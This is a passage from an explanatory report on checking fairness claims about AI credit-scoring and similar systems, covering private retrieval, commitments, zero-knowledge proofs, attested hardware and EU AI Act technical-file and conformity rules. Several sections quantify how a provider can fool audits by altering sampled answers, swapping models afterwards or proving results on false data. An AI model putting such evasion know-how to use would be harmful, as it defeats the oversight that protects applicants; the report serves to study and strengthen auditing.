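In four datasets, the tests kept the provider's ratio far below 0.80. In the other three, the provider could pass even with the larger sample. Two of these started with ratios fairly close to 0.80, so the provider had less to change. In the third, the fraud data, only about 1% of cases had the outcome that counted, so changing a few records changed the ratio a lot. The provider in these experiments knew which tests it faced and could draw up to 100 samples at each setting, so the figures are close to a worst case.

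Larger samples help. Lafargue and colleagues recommend combining several tests and not letting the provider choose the sample. But the tests require access to the full dataset, and an authority with that access can calculate the true ratio directly, so the tests are useful mainly for showing that the provider tried to deceive the auditor. They also can't detect whether the provider falsified the full dataset.

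### Hiding the real queries among others

Godinot and colleagues propose that the auditor and provider first agree on a large set of candidate cases. The provider runs its model on all of them and records the answers in a table that it can't change later. The auditor then secretly picks the cases for the audit and collects only those answers.

Private information retrieval lets the auditor fetch an answer from the provider's table without revealing which one. The auditor sends an encrypted list of zeros with a single 1 in the position of the answer it wants. The provider multiplies its table by this list and returns the chosen answer in a form that only the auditor can decrypt. In the version that Godinot and colleagues use, the auditor can also check that the provider hasn't changed the table since committing to it.

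A provider that wants to cheat now has to change answers throughout the candidate set. Suppose the auditor picks its 400 applications from 2,000, with half of each set from each group. Godinot and colleagues prove that a provider will pass with probability 1 − δ if it changes

(d − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min

answers, where N_min is the size of the smaller group in the candidate set. For a 95% chance of passing, the lender would change (0.01 + 0.209) × 1,000, or about 220 answers. That is 11% of the total, and 20 verified queries would expose it 90% of the time, compared with 9.5% in the ordinary audit.

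The real gain is smaller because the formula gives a sufficient number of changes rather than the minimum. A standard statistical approximation suggests that about 80 changes would give this lender a 95% chance of passing, and the auditor would then detect them 56% of the time. A lender that accepts a 50% chance of passing needs to change only 10 of the 2,000 answers. That is the same share as 2 in 400, so the chance of detection falls back to 9.5%.

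The researchers also applied their formulas to three real datasets, assuming that the provider wanted to hide half of its gap and the auditor had 50 verified queries. The calculated chance of detection rose from 20% to 36% for gender in credit card data and from 68% to 90% for race in data on Florida defendants. It rose only from 1.5% to 2.8% for language in a hate-speech dataset, because the gap was tiny and the smaller group made up 8% of the cases.

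The retrieval itself is quick. Fetching one answer from a one-gigabyte database took about 0.12 seconds, and a list of yes-or-no decisions would be far smaller. The provider must agree to the procedure and run its model on every candidate, but it doesn't have to reveal the model or more answers than in an ordinary audit. If regulators could have hidden their searches from Meta in a similar way, Meta would have had to clean up the results for many more search terms, which is closer to what the regulators wanted.

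### Changing the model after the audit

Even if every audit answer was honest, the provider can switch models afterwards. The new model only has to give the same answers on the cases that the auditor checked. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much unfairness this always allows. If N is the number of people whose decisions the provider could reverse to widen the gap, b is the number the auditor checks and s is the size of the larger group, the gap can grow by at least

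(N − b) / s

or by zero if b is larger than N.

Suppose the lender has 1,000 applicants in each group and the audited model approves 700 in group A and 600 in group B. The lender could widen the gap by approving the 300 it denied in group A and denying the 600 it approved in group B, so N = 900. After an audit of 400 people, the gap could still grow by 500/1,000 = 0.5, from 0.10 to 0.60. After an audit of 800, it could grow by 0.1. These figures are the best case for the auditor, because they assume that the auditor checks only people whose decisions the lender would want to reverse. If the auditor must check 200 people from each group, and the gap in the sample must be within 0.05 of the true gap, the gap could still grow by at least 0.67 after those 400 checks.

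The bound assumes the worst case, a company that can build a model with any pattern of decisions and wants the largest possible gap. A real lender would lose money by refusing hundreds of good customers. When Verma and colleagues tried ordinary models, the gap grew by much less than the bound allows. With a simple model of the data on Florida defendants, about 50 checks left little room for manipulation. Larger audits always helped, but a single audit can't certify what a provider does later. The auditor has to repeat the audit or find a way to tie the provider to the model that was tested.

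### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A provider can commit to a model with a short string calculated from the model's file, called a cryptographic commitment. The string reveals nothing about the model, but the provider can't later substitute a different file and claim it is the original. If a lender publishes a commitment before the audit, the auditor can later ask it to show that its real decisions came from the committed model. The commitment alone doesn't show this, because it doesn't link each decision to the file.

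A zero-knowledge proof can link the committed model to its decisions. It lets a checker verify that a calculation on secret data gave a certain result, without learning anything else about the data. The lender could keep the weights secret and still prove that the model it committed to denies a particular application. If the statement were false, the lender would have almost no chance of producing a proof that passed the check.

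*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) presented an early system that uses such proofs to show that a neural network has individual fairness, meaning that it treats similar people similarly. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) reports that FairProof took about four minutes per answer for a network with only 130 parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.

Franzese and colleagues built a system that covers the decisions real customers receive. Each customer gives the auditor a commitment to their application, so the provider can't substitute another one later. The provider then proves that its committed model produced a sample of the decisions and that the gap between groups is below a set limit. The customer waits about 0.23 seconds. The provider does the slow part later, which takes about 9.7 seconds per query for a network with 42.5 million parameters.

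*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) calculates an upper limit on the gap from the model's weights and summary figures about the population, such as each group's average for every feature, instead of proving individual decisions. In the lender's formula, if 90% of group B and 30% of group A live in flagged postcodes, the postcode alone makes the groups' average risk scores differ by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 points. This calculation doesn't require looking at any individual application. The system proved such a limit for a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. But the limit can be higher than the true gap, and the proof contains no evidence about the decisions people actually received.

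Proofs can also cover training. Franzese and colleagues describe an earlier system, Confidential-PROFITT, which proves that a provider trained a decision tree or a random forest (a collection of such trees) with a particular fairness-aware method. For a much larger model, a language model with 13 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues report that zkLLM can prove in 15 minutes, using graphics processors, that the model produced a single answer.

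| System | What it proves | Model size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential-PROFITT | The provider used a fairness-aware training method | Decision trees and random forests | Well under a second per query, excluding proofs of individual decisions |
| FairProof, by Yadav and colleagues | The model treats similar people similarly | 130 parameters | About 4 minutes per answer |
| OATH, by Franzese and colleagues | The gap in real decisions is below a limit | 42.5 million parameters | 0.23 seconds for the customer, 9.7 seconds later |
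| FairZK, by Zhang and colleagues | An upper limit on the gap, from weights and averages | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds in total |
| zkLLM | One answer came from the model | 13 billion parameters | 15 minutes per answer |

These computing demands are manageable for an ordinary credit-scoring model. For a lender that uses a large language model, proving the answers to a 400-query audit would take 100 hours on the same equipment, at 15 minutes per answer. The proofs would show only that the answers came from the committed model.

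None of these systems proves anything about explanations. In principle, a provider can prove any calculation, so the lender could prove that it computed the Shapley values in a denial notice correctly from its committed model. This would rule out invented numbers. But the proof would be just as valid if the lender had compared the applicant with the average applicant, which leaves the postcode out of the notice.

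### Attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. In a step called attestation, the processor signs a statement that identifies the program. If the lender ran its model this way, each decision could come with evidence that the audited model had produced it. The same hardware could run the auditor's test on the lender's data without showing the auditor the data. Park, Kim and Lim proposed fairness audits on such hardware in 2022.

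The model runs more or less normally, so this method avoids the long calculations that zero-knowledge proofs require and is easier to use with large models. But the auditor has to trust the hardware. Godinot and colleagues point out that this means trusting the manufacturer, and that the practical demands of installing the hardware limit where regulators can use it. The lender may also keep the machine in its own building, where it has more opportunity than an outsider to tamper with it.

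Attestation shows which program ran in the sealed area, but not whether its decisions were fair. To prove something about fairness or training, the provider has to run the fairness test or the training there too, and the result still depends on the quality of the data used.

### Valid proofs from false data

Zero-knowledge proofs have the same weakness. Franzese and colleagues describe how a dishonest provider could defeat a proof that covers only training. The provider could assemble an easy dataset on which the model looks fair, then prove that the model passed on that dataset. The calculation would be correct, but the result would be little evidence of how fairly the model treats the people who apply for loans.

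Their own system reduces this risk because it uses the applications that customers committed to. But it assumes that each application states the person's group. This lender doesn't use race as an input, so someone would have to supply it separately. If the lender did so and recorded some people's race wrongly, it could prove that the gap was small when the real gap was larger.

A proof based on summary figures depends on those figures in the same way. Suppose the lender used national statistics in which half of each group lives in a flagged postcode. The lender could then prove from these figures that the postcode makes no difference to the gap between the groups' average scores. Among its own applicants, where the shares are 90% and 30%, the postcode would still create a difference of 1.2 points. An auditor can check the proof without trusting the lender, but has to get the figures about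 applicants from a source that the lender doesn't control.

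## What must an EU technical file contain, and who checks it?

The EU AI Act relies mainly on the technical file, which the provider of a high-risk AI system must write before selling the system or starting to use it. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives credit scoring as an example of a high-risk use, so a lender in the EU that builds its own scoring model will need such a file, though not before December 2027. The Act doesn't require the lender to use cryptographic proofs or sealed hardware.

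### The calendar after the 2026 changes

The Act became law in 2024, and its rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the standards that providers needed and many of the national authorities were not ready in time. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

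Sources give different dates for the EU's adoption of this regulation. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026. The Official Journal, which publishes the binding text of EU laws, records the Parliament's position on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June. The presidents of both institutions signed the regulation on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release from June, is also consistent with the later date, as it reports final approval by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

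Some systems may never need a technical file. The rules cover a system already in use before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that launches its model in November 2027 and leaves the design alone could therefore keep using it without a file. The regulation doesn't specify whether retraining the same model on new data counts as a significant change. But high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

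### The nine items of Annex IV

*Article 11*, in the European Commission's updated text, requires the provider to keep the file up to date and to give authorities the information they need in a clear and comprehensive form. *Annex IV*, also on the Commission's site, lists the minimum contents in nine items. Some are claims about how the system behaves, which an auditor who can run the system can test. Others describe how the provider worked, and an auditor can check those only against records and what staff remember. The table below separates these two kinds of content, which are mixed together in Annex IV.

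| Item | What the file must contain | Type of claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Purpose, provider, version, links with other software and hardware, user interface, instructions for use | Description, which an auditor can compare with the product |
| 2(a) | Steps of development, including any ready-made models or tools | Process |
| 2(b) | General logic, main design choices, what the system optimises for, relevance of parameters, expected output, trade-offs | Behaviour for the logic, relevance and output; process for the reasons and trade-offs |
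| 2(c) | Architecture and computing resources | Structure, which an auditor can compare with the code |
| 2(d) | Origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of the training data | Process, though an auditor can inspect the data |
| 2(e) | Human oversight that the system needs, including help with interpreting outputs | Process for the assessment; behaviour for how well the help works |
| 2(f) | Changes planned in advance and how the system will stay compliant | Process, until the changes happen |
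| 2(g) | Test methods, data and metrics, potential discriminatory effects, test logs and signed reports | Behaviour |
| 2(h) | Cybersecurity measures | Partly behaviour, since an auditor can try to break them |
| 3 | Capabilities and limits, accuracy overall and for particular groups, foreseeable risks, oversight, input data | Mostly behaviour |
| 4 | Why the performance metrics suit the system | Argument |
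| 5 | Risk management system | Process |
| 6 | Changes over the system's lifetime | Process |
| 7 | Harmonised standards applied, or the solutions used instead | Mostly process |
| 8 | Copy of the declaration of conformity | Legal statement |
| 9 | Monitoring after release | Process |

The lender's file might state that the model approves 93% of group A and 82% of group B. Those figures are roughly true if 30% of group A and 90% of group B live in flagged postcodes, and the other two marks are equally common in both groups. An authority could check them by running the model on suitable records, and would find the error if the lender had written 90% for both. The file might also state that a committee reviewed every feature for bias. To check that, the authority would need minutes or witnesses, and the statement could be true even if the committee had approved the use of postcodes with little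 scrutiny.

Item 2(g) requires *all* test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. Requiring all of them helps guard against cherry-picking. If a lender tested its explanations with both zero and the average applicant as the replacement but kept only the flattering report, its file would arguably be incomplete. But several other items apply only "where relevant" or "as appropriate", and the provider is the first to decide what is relevant.

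To report discriminatory effects, the lender also needs to know applicants' race, which its model doesn't take as an input. The amended Act lets providers process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and no other data will do. They may not give other parties access to the data, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The data may therefore be gone while the figures based on it are still in the file, and an authority that wanted to recalculate the gap might have to find its own data.

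Smaller companies may give the same information on a simplified form that the Commission must draw up. The 2026 changes extended this option to "small mid-caps", firms that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise.

### What the file must state about logic and explanations

Annex IV has no item specifically on explainability. The closest is item 2(b), which requires a description of the system's general logic, the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, and "the relevance of the different parameters". The lender would have to set out its scoring formula and explain why it chose to use postcodes.

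Annex IV doesn't define "relevance", so the lender could measure it in more than one way. Ranked by points, the postcode comes second, behind the missed payment. But 80% of applicants live in flagged postcodes, so the postcode adds 1.6 points to the average applicant's score, more than the missed payment (0.6) or the card use (0.1). Both rankings are accurate, and a lender that wanted to play down the postcode would rank by points. The lender should state in the file which measure it uses.

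The provider of a neural network may not know its general logic. The Commission says in its overview that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision. The provider can still describe the architecture and the training goal truthfully, but any account of what the trained network relies on will be a post-hoc explanation, which may not be faithful.

Items 2(e) and 3 also cover the technical measures that help deployers interpret the system's outputs. If the lender's software shows loan officers a SHAP value for each feature, the file must describe that tool. Annex IV doesn't expressly require evidence that the SHAP values are faithful. An authority could argue that it does so indirectly, because item 2(g) requires the provider to describe how it measured compliance with the Act's other requirements. One of those is that deployers can interpret the output, and a misleading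 explanation is unlikely to meet it. The argument seems good, but providers who don't want to run faithfulness tests can reply that the text doesn't mention them.

### Internal control by the provider

Conformity assessment has two main routes. Under *Annex VI*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider assesses itself. It checks that its quality management system, meaning its procedures for design, testing and record-keeping, complies with the Act. It examines the technical file to decide whether the AI system meets the requirements. It then checks that the development process and the plans for monitoring the system after release are consistent with the file.

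None of these steps requires the provider to run the finished system and compare the results with the file. The provider should have tested the system during development, but if someone copied a figure into the file incorrectly, or chose it to make the system look better, all three steps could still end in approval.

*Article 43*, on the European Commission's site, makes this the only route for every use in Annex III except biometrics. So no one outside the company has to read the file on the lender's model before it goes into use.

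| System | Route | Outside check before release |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, with harmonised standards or the EU's common specifications fully applied | Provider chooses Annex VI or VII | Only if the provider chooses Annex VII |
| Other biometrics | Annex VII | Yes |
| Credit scoring, recruitment, education and the remaining Annex III uses | Annex VI | No |
| AI in products such as medical devices and toys | The procedure in the product's own law, with the AI requirements added | Depends on the product's law |

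A provider can also conclude that its system isn't high-risk, even though Annex III lists the use. This exception covers systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the assessment.

### Assessment by a notified body

Under *Annex VII*, on the European Commission's site, the provider applies to a notified body and submits the technical file along with the documents on its quality management system. It must also declare that it hasn't lodged the same application with another notified body. The notified body assesses both sets of documents, and can go beyond them in several ways:

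- **Data.** It gets full access to the training, validation and testing data where this is relevant and necessary for its task.
- **Tests.** It can require more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
- **The model.** It can get access to the trained model, including its parameters, but only after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. It has to give reasons, and laws on trade secrets and intellectual property still apply.
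- **Premises.** After approval, it carries out periodic audits, can visit the places where the provider develops and tests the system, and may test the system again.

If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate. If it fails because of its training data, the provider has to retrain it before applying again. The provider also has to report any later change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether the change needs a new assessment.

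Allowing access to the model only as a last resort protects trade secrets but makes concealment harder to detect. The notified body has to show that outside tests aren't enough, but a model that hides its use of postcodes from those tests will pass them, so there may be no suspicious result to justify looking inside. The notified body could still ask for the weights because, as Casper and colleagues point out, black-box tests can't rule out a failure, but a provider could answer that this is true of every system.

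The 2026 amendments widened what an assessor examines for AI in regulated products. The original Act already gave assessors rights to data, tests and models. The amendments add an assessment of the quality management system, access to premises and periodic audits. Machinery, however, moved to a separate list of products for which sector laws will set the AI requirements.

In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) question whether several of the product procedures suit AI. They also argue that relying on product law distorts how risk is classified. AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the product's own law requires a third-party assessment, and lawmakers may have set the threshold for that assessment with other dangers in mind. The four researchers work for Germany's accreditation body, which oversees assessors, so they know the procedures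 well but are also part of the system they are judging. Their article was accepted in March 2026, before the EU adopted the amendments.

### The declaration, the authorities and the fines

After either route, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, which states that the system meets the requirements and makes the provider responsible for that statement. For a self-assessed system, the declaration shows only that the provider is willing to assert that the system complies.

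National market surveillance authorities can check the file later. For a bank's credit model, the authority is normally the national financial supervisor. *Article 74*, on the European Commission's site, requires providers to give these authorities full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data, as far as their tasks require. An authority can obtain source code on a reasoned request if it needs the code to assess conformity and checks based on the data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

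Article 74 mentions source code but not trained weights, whereas Annex VII names both the trained model and its parameters. The difference could be important for a neural network, because what the model learned is in the weights. The code might be a few hundred lines that would look the same whether or not the model had learned to penalise a postcode. Authorities also have general powers under EU product law to demand technical information, which may cover the weights. The same law lets them inspect without warning and obtain samples under a cover identity, and Article 74 lets them do both remotely. An authority that can pose as an ordinary customer has a better chance of testing the system the public gets.

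Bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain files. An equality body investigating the lender would ask the market surveillance authority, which must get the documents from the lender if it doesn't already have them. The refused applicant has no such access, and the right to an explanation of a decision is separate.

Under the original Act (European Union, 2024), a company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to authorities or notified bodies can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €20 million. The 2026 changes limit the fine for small mid-caps to the *lower* figure, so one with a turnover of €100 million could be fined at most €1 million.

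This fine applies only to information given "in reply to a request", so a false statement in a file that nobody asks for doesn't trigger it. The provider would still be breaching its duty to keep a proper file, which carries a higher maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of turnover, but an authority is unlikely to discover the breach without asking for the file.

### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

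The Act's requirements are broad. For example, it requires an appropriate level of accuracy without giving a percentage. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to supply the detail. Once the Official Journal has published the reference to a standard, a system that conforms to it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, unless an authority proves otherwise.

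In May 2023, the Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. European Parliament Research reports that the first harmonised standard, on quality management systems, appeared in October 2026. The rest were still in development. A provider could follow this standard perfectly and still have a model that discriminates, because the standard concerns how the company organises its work.

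The delay in standards affects the two routes differently. A provider of biometric systems can't choose self-assessment until either the relevant standards exist or the Commission issues common specifications in their place, so missing standards lead to more outside checks. The lender assesses itself with or without standards. Without them, it must describe in its file the solutions it adopted instead, so the lender sets the level of detail and then judges whether the file meets it.

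One planned standard, prEN 18285, covers conformity assessment. According to VDE, a German electrical engineering association, it would set out assessment phases and the types of evidence needed for each requirement. If it required assessors to check results as well as read about them, it could make the file harder to fake.

### General-purpose models

If the lender builds its system on another company's large language model, the Act treats that model separately. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation. *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires a general description of the model, including the tasks the developer intends it to perform, and information about its design and training. These models don't go through a conformity assessment before release.

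The Commission enforces these duties and has had its full powers since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, request information and corrective measures, and impose sanctions, according to bank.lv, the website of Latvia's central bank. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. Because the Commission can evaluate a model itself, it doesn't have to rely on the developer's documents. There are no harmonised standards for these models, and as of October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested any. Developers can follow a code of practice, but this doesn't give them a presumption of conformity.

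The lender remains responsible for its own file, even though the developer holds much of the information it needs. The two companies must therefore agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the developer will provide. The 2026 changes made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine.

### Should providers assess themselves?

One argument for self-assessment is that it costs less. Outside assessment means paying fees and preparing for audits, and most companies in the EU are small. A provider can also know its data and code better than an outside assessor, while notified bodies would have to recruit experts in fields from facial recognition to language models. Self-assessment is also faster. A system needs a new assessment after every substantial modification, so a lender that often made such changes could spend much of its time waiting for a notified body's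 approval. Capacity is a real constraint, and the 2026 regulation lists the late arrival of national assessment frameworks among its reasons for changing the Act.

However, the provider chooses the tests, interprets the results, writes the file and decides whether it is good enough. Even an honest company can go wrong at each step by favouring the comparison that makes its model look better. A dishonest one risks little if authorities rarely request files. If the lender with a turnover of €2 billion thinks there is a 1 in 50 chance that anyone will request its file, the €20 million maximum fine for misleading information has an expected cost of at most €400,000. An authority could also make it withdraw the model, which might cost more, but the chance of that is also low.

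A notified body is an imperfect alternative because the provider usually chooses and pays it. Jacobs and colleagues note that other scholars have criticised this reliance on private bodies that contract with the companies they assess. A notified body also starts with the provider's documents and might go no further. Still, it can insist on a test before the public is exposed to the system, and no outsider has to do that for a credit model today.

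Self-assessment seems defensible for the process items in Annex IV, because an outsider checking them would mostly be reading the company's records. It is much harder to defend for claims about accuracy and discrimination, which an outsider can test and the provider has a motive to get wrong. Article 43 allows the Commission to extend Annex VII "or parts thereof" to credit scoring and the other self-assessed uses, after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. The Commission could therefore require an independent test of the lender's approval rates and let the lender assess the rest of the file.

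## How can the claims in a technical file be checked against the system?

The lender's technical file is one long argument for approval. An auditor can't test the argument as a whole, but can test the separate statements in it. A workable procedure has six steps:

1. Split the file into single claims.
2. Decide what evidence would support or refute each claim.
3. Confirm that the file describes the version now in use.
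4. Re-run a sample of the tests that the provider reports.
5. Run new tests that the provider didn't report.
6. Record which claims nobody could check, and why.

### Splitting the file into claims

Suppose the file states that the lender "tested the model carefully, found no unfairness between groups, and confirmed that postcode has no material influence". Each of these three claims needs different evidence. To check the claim about testing, the auditor needs dated test logs. To check the claim about groups, the auditor needs a definition of fairness and a set of decisions.

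The claim about postcode isn't testable yet because "material" is ambiguous. The claim could mean that the postcode has a small weight, that it rarely changes a decision, or that the model is just as accurate without it. The auditor should ask the lender which meaning it intended and agree on a numerical threshold before running any tests. For example, they could agree that changing only the postcode flag should reverse no more than 1% of decisions. If the lender won't commit to a testable version, the auditor should record the claim as untestable.

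### Controls and tests

Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, offer a detailed list of possible evidence. They break the Act's obligations for high-risk systems into 11 requirements, 48 sub-requirements and 66 checks. Each check is either a control, which examines how the organisation works, or a test, which examines how the system behaves. Each also has at least one target: the data, the model, the company's processes or the final product. For the lender, the checks might look like this:

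| Target | Control | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Does the lender log every change to its records? | Do the records contain too few people from some groups? |
| Model | Can the lender trace each version to its training data? | Do predicted default rates match actual ones? |
| Processes | Did a named person approve the release? | Does the system cope with extreme loads? |
| Final product | Can a loan officer overrule the system? | Does changing the postcode reverse decisions? |

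Of the 66 checks, 53 are controls and only 13 are tests. Even some of the tests only establish whether the provider has done some testing. The test on deliberate attacks, for example, covers whether the provider carries out such attacks, but not how often they succeed. The test on explanations covers whether the system explains its outputs through a recognised method, such as feature attribution or a surrogate model. The surrogate that persuaded the law students would pass, since none of the checks covers whether an explanation is faithful. Buscemi and colleagues intend others to extend the list, and a faithfulness test would be a good first addition.

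They applied it to a system that the Swedish vehicle maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. According to their table, engineers can overrule the system, developers tried it under heavy simulated traffic and against synthetic attacks, and SHAP values help them check which features it relies on. But the table contains no detection rate, false-alarm rate or response time, and some entries are only plans, such as a fallback to simpler rules if the model fails. The case is a useful example of how to organise the checks, but it isn't evidence that the system would pass them. The lender could fill in every row of such a table without giving any results, so the auditor should ask for a result in each row as well as a description.

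### Does the file describe the system in use?

A correct test result can't verify a claim about the current system if it comes from an older version. *VERA* (2026), which presents a dashboard for assessing language models, points out that companies write release documents after a test run. If developers then repeat or update the run, the document can lose its connection to the results.

*Governance-as-Code* (2026) describes a chatbot that gave regulated advice based on 84,000 documents. Its operators rebuilt the document collection every week without reassessing the system. Over six weeks, three rebuilds raised the rate of made-up content from 3.2% to 7.1% on a fixed set of 500 questions, but nobody updated the system's fact sheet. An automatic comparison of hashes detected the first rebuild. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and it changes if anything in the file changes.

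An auditor can do the same check by comparing the hash of the tested model with the hash of the live one. But the hash has to cover everything that affects a decision, including the cut-off, the list of flagged postcodes and any rules that run before or after the model. Suppose the lender originally denied only applicants who scored above 5. The postcode would then decide the outcome only for people with both a missed payment and high card use, who make up 2% of applicants at the rates used earlier. If the lender lowers the cut-off to 3, the postcode decides the outcome for 18%. A hash of the model's weights alone would be the same in both cases.

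*The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) advises buyers of AI systems to "ask for records, not descriptions". It suggests asking the vendor to restore the evidence for an output that the system produced before its latest update. The auditor could pick a loan the lender refused last year and ask the lender to recalculate the score with the model, cut-off and postcode list it used at the time. If the lender can't do this, nobody can check whether the denial notice was accurate.

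### When an updated system becomes a new one

Under the EU AI Act, a system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change after release that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) examines how to decide when such a change has happened.

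The definition is hard to apply. Ferrario describes a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During a respiratory disease outbreak, the provider retrains it every night for about a month and adds fairness constraints and counterfactual explanations. The hospital's own engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists that it is the same system, but clinicians find the new explanations useless and want a full reassessment.

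Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same if its function, the requirements that define its proper functioning, and its overall level of performance on those requirements all stay the same. By this test, the fairness constraints changed the requirements and so created a new system, unless the provider had planned for them. The overall level would combine measures such as accuracy, safety and fairness into a few broad bands, and only a move from one band to another would raise the question of reassessment.

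With bands, providers would not have to reassess a system after every small fluctuation. But a combined score can hide the change that matters most. If retraining made the lender's model more accurate but also widened the gap between groups, the two effects could cancel out in the score. Ferrario would require providers to declare and justify the weight they give each measure, so an auditor could at least see the trade-off.

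Tests of a model's old weights don't show how it behaves after retraining, even if the law treats it as the same system. After any change, the auditor should repeat the tests behind the most important claims, whether or not the law requires a new assessment.

Copies of a system raise a similar problem. Ferrario notes that the Act has no rule for deciding whether two systems in use at once count as the same system, at least for uses such as credit scoring that no product law covers. If two banks bought the lender's model and one set its cut-off at 3 and the other at 5, a finding about postcode at one bank would not apply to the other.

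### Repeating old tests and adding new ones

The auditor should choose at random which reported tests to repeat, and only after the provider has submitted the file. If 6 of 60 reported figures are wrong, an auditor who repeats 20 of the tests has a 92% chance of including at least one of the 6.

It helps to run each test twice, first with the provider's data and code and then with data the auditor collected. If the first run doesn't reproduce the reported figure, the provider made an error or tested a different version of the system. If only the second result differs, the provider's test data may not represent the system's users.

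A figure can also be correct and leave out a serious problem. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, rebuilt a model that an art installation had used to recognise four emotions in viewers' faces and change a film in response. The documented accuracy was about 54%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. But new tests showed that the model's confidence in its answers was only about 27%, which means it barely distinguished between the four options. The accuracy figures did not show this.

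They then improved the model and assessed it again using a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. Accuracy rose to 68% and confidence to 79%, and they concluded that the model met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness. However, accuracy was only 46% for people aged 70 or over. The researchers accepted this because they couldn't find more data and older people weren't the installation's main audience. They reported the figure, but a file that gave only the overall verdict would have left it out. The model may also have become overconfident, since its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 11 points.

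### Testing the claim about postcode

The lender has now agreed that "no material influence" means that changing the postcode flag reverses no more than 1% of decisions. The refused applicant's neighbour has a missed payment, a flagged postcode and ordinary card use. Removing the flag cuts the neighbour's score from 5 to 3 and changes the decision from refusal to approval, so this case counts as one reversal.

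A single case shows that the postcode can decide an outcome, but not how often it does. The table shows what the auditor can learn with different kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor can find out |
|---|---|
| Documents only | The model uses postcode. If the file includes the formula, the auditor can work out that the claim is false. If it only lists the inputs, the claim can't be checked. |
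| Queries that return decisions | Changing the flag reverses about 18 decisions in 100 randomly chosen applications. |
| Queries that return scores | The flag adds 2 points for every applicant, including those whose decision stays the same. |
| Code and data | The weight of 2, how the lender chose the flagged postcodes, which other inputs track postcode, and what tests the lender ran before making the claim. |

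An auditor can refute the claim with queries alone if the queries reach the live system. The auditor needs to test a range of applicants, because the lender would deny some of them, like the original refused applicant, with or without the flag.

The 18% figure understates how much the postcode matters to people who are denied a loan. The lender denies 16.4% of all applicants, including 14.4% who would have got the loan without the flag, so the postcode decides 88% of denials.

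The lender might have made the claim in good faith after looking at an attribution chart. If the chart compares the neighbour with the average applicant, who probably lives in a flagged postcode too, the postcode's bar is only a sixth as long as the missed payment's. The chart is correct, but it doesn't show what would happen without the flag.

A different chart from the same model would count against the claim. Companies often summarise a model by averaging the size of each feature's Shapley value over all applicants, ignoring the sign. Here the averages are 0.96 for the missed payment, 0.64 for the postcode and 0.18 for card use, so the postcode accounts for more than a third of the total. The auditor should find out which chart the lender used, but neither chart measures how many decisions the postcode reverses.

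Confirming such a claim takes more work than refuting it. Suppose the lender builds a new model without the flag and repeats the claim. The auditor would need to change the postcode in about 300 random applications and see no reversals to be 95% confident that the true reversal rate is below 1%. The new model could still use the applicant's bank branch as a substitute for postcode, and an auditor who changed only the postcode would miss this. With the training data, the auditor could check which remaining inputs predict the postcode well and test those too.

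### Choosing among equally accurate models

A company can mislead an auditor without falsifying anything, even if the auditor has the code and data. Suppose two loan models each predict correctly for 850 of 1,000 applicants but disagree about 60 people, and each is right for 30 of them. The lender could defend choosing either model by its accuracy, but the choice would determine which of those 60 people get loans.

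Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, studied how a company could exploit this. In what they call soft manipulation, the company trains many ordinary models and keeps the one that gives the result it wants. In hard manipulation, it trains one model and then edits the model's parameters to change a particular result. They worked out which levels of access would expose each method:

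| What the auditor receives | Hard manipulation | Soft manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and outputs | Not caught | Not caught |
| Also black-box queries | Not caught | Not caught |
| Also training data and code | Caught | Not caught |
| Also a plan registered in advance | Caught | Caught |

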